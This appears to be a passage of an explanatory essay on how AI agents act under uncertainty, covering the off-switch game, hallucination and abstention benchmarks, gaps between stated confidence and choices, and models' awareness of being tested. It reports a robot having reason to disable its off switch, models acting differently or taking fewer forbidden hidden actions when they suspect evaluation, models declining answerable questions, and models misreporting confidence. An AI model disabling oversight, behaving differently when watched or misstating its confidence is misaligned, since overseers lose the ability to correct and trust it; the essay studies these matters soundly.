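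An AI agent that acts might have a reason to defer to people as long as it is unsure what is best for them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and let them decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, who knows which it is. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average.

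If the robot has a credence *p* that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p*. When *p* is at least one half, the gain from waiting is 10(1 − *p*), which shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's credence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
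| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The gain from waiting is never negative if the person always chooses correctly. But if the person chooses wrongly 5% of the time, waiting is worth 10*p* − 0.5. A robot with a credence of 0.9 still does better to wait (8.5 against 8), but one with a credence of 0.99 does better to act (9.8 against 9.4), and so has a reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people would sometimes want this. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants.

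Designers could try to keep the robot deferential by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, but that uncertainty will shrink as it learns.

The robot in this game is unsure what the person wants, not how the world works. Doubt about a world model does not by itself make an agent willing to be switched off. A robot with a perfect map of the city could still defer because it doesn't know whether the customer prefers speed or care. If it knew exactly what the customer wanted but was unsure whether the bridge was open, it would have a reason to defer only if the person knew more about the bridge than it did.

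A robot can also become certain of the wrong goal. If the goals it considers don't include what people really want, more evidence may only make it surer of the closest wrong one, as it did for the courier who considered only 40% and 90%. The robot would then see little to gain from waiting, even when someone needed to stop it. Reserving some credence for "none of these goals" would give it a lasting reason to ask, provided it trusted people to recognize a bad action.

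## How current AI agents act when unsure what situation they are in

The robot in the off-switch game waits for a person because its designers gave it a formula for comparing waiting with acting, but few current AI agents follow such a formula. Developers usually build them on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and then from graded practice at tasks. Nobody can tell from the design what such an agent will do when it is unsure, so researchers have to test it.

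### Guessing and declining to answer

The simplest test is a factual question that the model can't answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, written so that only an expert would know the answers. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't look anything up, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

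Suppose a model gives *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct ones and *i* incorrect ones, and declines *a* questions. Its net score is 100(*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). Its hallucination rate is *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of incorrect answers among the questions it did not get right. For example, a model that is asked 100 questions and gets 60 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a net score of 50 and a hallucination rate of 25%. A wrong answer lowers the net score by as much as a right one raises it, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

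The two 4% rates in the table below come from Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The company published the other rates in October and November 2026. "Effort" sets how much computation a model uses to answer.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
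| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

These rates can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions, down from 92% for the previous model.

A model that often guesses can still get a high net score if it answers many questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current table with a score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the remainder. A model that answered only half the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 4% would give just two wrong answers per hundred questions and leave nearly fifty without a full answer.

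The hallucination rate measures behavior and is only weak evidence of what a model believes. A model that firmly believes something false about coal coke gets the same score as one that picks a number at random.

### Why models learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to the way developers train and grade models. Some errors arise because a model can't always distinguish true statements from plausible false ones. They persist because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that grade this way.

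Kalai and colleagues want the leading tests to change their scoring. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyzes a rule that would remove the incentive to guess. The examiner announces a threshold *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*)*t*/(1 − *t*) if it answers, which is positive only when *q* is above *t*. The deduction is 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. Artificial Analysis (2026) has taken a smaller step in this direction. Avoiding hallucinations now counts for 5% of its overall index of model ability, and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%.

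If grading is to blame, more training toward right answers could make models worse at declining. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found this in *AbstentionBench*, which tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no known answer, left out necessary information or rested on a false premise. Training models to reason at length before answering made them 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models did little better than small ones. The low rates for Google's models in 2026 suggest that the problem is not permanent, although they come from AA-Omniscience, a different test whose questions do have answers.

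A model can also decline too often. In *Know2Guess* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes a model decline to answer. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to decline. A model was more likely to decline a question if its confidence had been low in the first round, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of other factors, such as the subject of the question.

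The researchers also altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. The model declined less often when they pushed this activity toward the pattern typical of confident answers, and more often when they pushed it the other way. Because changing the internal state changed the behavior, this is better evidence of something like a credence than behavior alone. A model that declines may still have an opinion, since the models put more probability on some answers than on others, much as someone who suspends judgment may lean one way.

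### Whether choices match stated confidence

A model's confidence can affect its choices too much or too little. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose λ points for a wrong one and score 0 for declining to answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% when λ is 10.

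Wang and colleagues raised the penalty λ as high as 100, but the models still answered almost every question. The table shows results for three of the models on a very hard set of questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last two columns give the average score, scaled for the size of the penalty. For the final column, the researchers used each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer.

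| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Score with its own choices | Score with the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models did not use, and telling them to use it when deciding made almost no difference. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not be the probability that guides its choices.

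In other experiments, models responded more to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several in which models declined to answer more often as the penalty or the required confidence rose, though not in the right proportion. GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions even when the required confidence was only 10%. In another experiment, models chose better when researchers split the problem into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

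Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models' choices roughly fitted their stated confidence, after allowing for some dislike of risk. They offered each model a series of contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, on programming tasks chosen so that the model could do about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances of success. This is easier to reconcile with the study by Wang and colleagues than it looks, because they also found that choices mostly fitted stated confidence when penalties were low. A model that always expects to succeed will accept most even bets, whether or not it does any calculation.

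In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could explain many of a model's responses. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for three probability judgments and thirteen decisions. If a model has something like a credence, an observer should be able to infer it from some of these responses and use it to predict the rest.

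This worked well for the most capable models. When a model responded differently in two cases, the inferred number usually put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other responses.

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same choice in different ways. A bet that wins 4 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above 20%, so a model should treat it like an instruction to act above that probability. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

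Even the strongest models may not state everything that affects their choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and separately asked them to make a decision about the patient. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model used, knowing the decision would not help an observer predict whether the patient had the condition. It did help, though only slightly in the strongest models.

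These experiments repeat Ramsey's project with a better check, because the inferred credence has to predict choices that the researchers did not use to infer it. Smolin and Wilder admit that a skeptic could still deny that this is evidence of real belief. But the results show that treating a capable model as having credences is a good way to predict its choices, which is mostly what a designer or user needs to know.

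Sometimes an agent has the information it needs and still acts badly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. Before the model began to reason, the researchers could tell from its internal activity whether it had the key. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway.

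Letting the model reason first brought its moves closer to the best choices given its information and apparent preferences. The average shortfall fell from 0.47 to 0.27 on the study's scale, even though the model's position became harder to read from its activity. The measure is rough because the researchers had to infer the preferences from the moves, and after reasoning those preferences predicted only 45% of new moves, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four possible moves.

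A few experiments have also tested whether models avoid unknown odds, as people do with Ellsberg's urn. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 balls in an unknown mixture. Most of the models, which included small versions of Qwen and Llama, picked the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. An agent that judges bets by their lowest expected value would also pick the known urn, but so would an agent with a credence of 0.49 in drawing the winning color from the unknown one. The choice therefore suggests a dislike of unknown odds only if the agent makes it whichever color wins. The models may also have learned the usual answer from descriptions of the experiment in their training data.

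### Noticing that the picture is wrong

An agent that acts on provisional assumptions about its task needs to drop them when they fail. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains that logicians distinguish two ways of doing this. In revision, an agent changes its beliefs to fit new information. In contraction, which is closer to suspending judgment, it gives up a belief without accepting the opposite. For example, if the courier believes the bridge is closed only because of a notice, and then learns the notice was a prank, the courier should go back to being undecided.

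*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) compares people and language models on games whose rules they have to discover by playing. In 144 attempts, people drew 15 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 11. One player thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then discovered that clicking its end was enough. People recovered from 916 of 1,002 failed moves toward a goal (91%), and models recovered from 728 of 822 (89%). The similar rates are encouraging, but an agent can recover by trying something else without working out why the first attempt failed.

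Smaller models sometimes repeat a command they have just seen fail instead of trying something else. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines this behavior. Agent software normally adds the failed command to the model's record, followed by the error message. The message should warn the model, but the record also shows the exact wording of the failed command to a system that learned to continue text.

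Agents can also misjudge their own abilities. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the models kept predicting success more than half the time, although they could see from earlier contracts that they failed about half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose. The odds of success it reported fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as a strong dislike of risk. But its real estimate may have fallen more than the one it reported, and its choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In a separate test with longer programming tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

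Some designers therefore keep the agent's picture of the world outside the language model. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that records rules about its environment and the evidence for each. The agent checks a new rule against further evidence before using it, and narrows or drops the rule if later evidence contradicts it. This makes it easier to see what the agent is relying on, though the language model still has to detect contradictions and act on the corrected rules.

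### When the situation may be a test

AI agents can be unsure whether a situation is real, because researchers often put them in invented ones to see how they behave. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 conversations and records of agents at work, and asked models to tell which came from tests and which from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The people they asked did better, at 92%.

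Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report it published with the model in September 2025, records this in about 13% of transcripts from a series of automated safety tests. Because the model may have suspected a test in other transcripts without saying so, Anthropic's researchers also suppressed internal activity associated with recognizing tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some cases.

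Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported a similar effect that month. They found that models took fewer forbidden hidden actions when their reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated. The models' behavior evidently depended on what situation they thought they were in, so their test results may have made them look safer than they were.

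Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. The safe behaviors it lists include acting consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing the model. On long tasks that Claude carries out by itself, Anthropic asks it to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, to consider what would be at stake if the situation were real, and to err on the side of caution.

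This advice is about how to act, so Claude can follow it without believing that every situation is real, much as a person can accept a map without believing it. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's computer and finds a large folder of customer records. The customers have names like "Test User 7", so the agent suspects that researchers made them up. It can delete the folder at once or ask someone first.

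| Action | The situation is a test | The situation is real |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 10 | −1,000 |
| Ask first | 8 | 8 |

If the agent's credence that this is a test is *q*, deleting the folder is worth 10*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*), or 1,010*q* − 1,000. This exceeds 8, the value of asking, only if *q* is above 0.998, so an agent should ask whether it is 60% or 95% confident. If the researchers would count the deletion as a failure, asking is better whether or not this is a test, and the agent doesn't need to estimate *q*.

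Even an agent that is good at recognizing tests can be wrong most of the times it suspects one, if tests are rare. Suppose it recognizes 95% of tests and mistakes only 5% of real situations for tests, but just one situation in a hundred is a test. Out of 10,000 situations, it will correctly flag 95 tests and wrongly flag 495 real situations, so only about 16% of the situations it flags are tests. If it were careless whenever it suspected a test, it would usually be careless in a real situation, where it could do real harm.

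The argument works because asking first does little harm in either case. It fails when even the cautious action could do serious harm. Suppose an agent that monitors a factory sees readings that mean a tank is about to burst, but someone may have faked them. Shutting down the factory causes a loss of 100, and ignoring a genuine warning causes a loss of 1,000. If there is no time to ask, the agent should shut the factory down only if it thinks the probability that the readings are genuine is above 0.1, so it has to judge the odds. If it always treated such readings as genuine, anyone who could fake them could stop the factory.

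Comparing the stakes doesn't help an agent that is completely certain it is in a test, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the situation is real. It would need a fixed rule to ask before deleting anything. Consistency is not enough either, since an agent that deletes the folder both in tests and in real situations is consistent.

Treating every test as possibly real can also spoil some tests. Researchers who want to know whether a model could break into a computer network may build a sealed-off copy and ask the model to try. If the model holds back in case the network is real, they will underestimate its abilities. They can tell the model that the network is a copy, but someone seeking help with a real attack would tell it the same thing.
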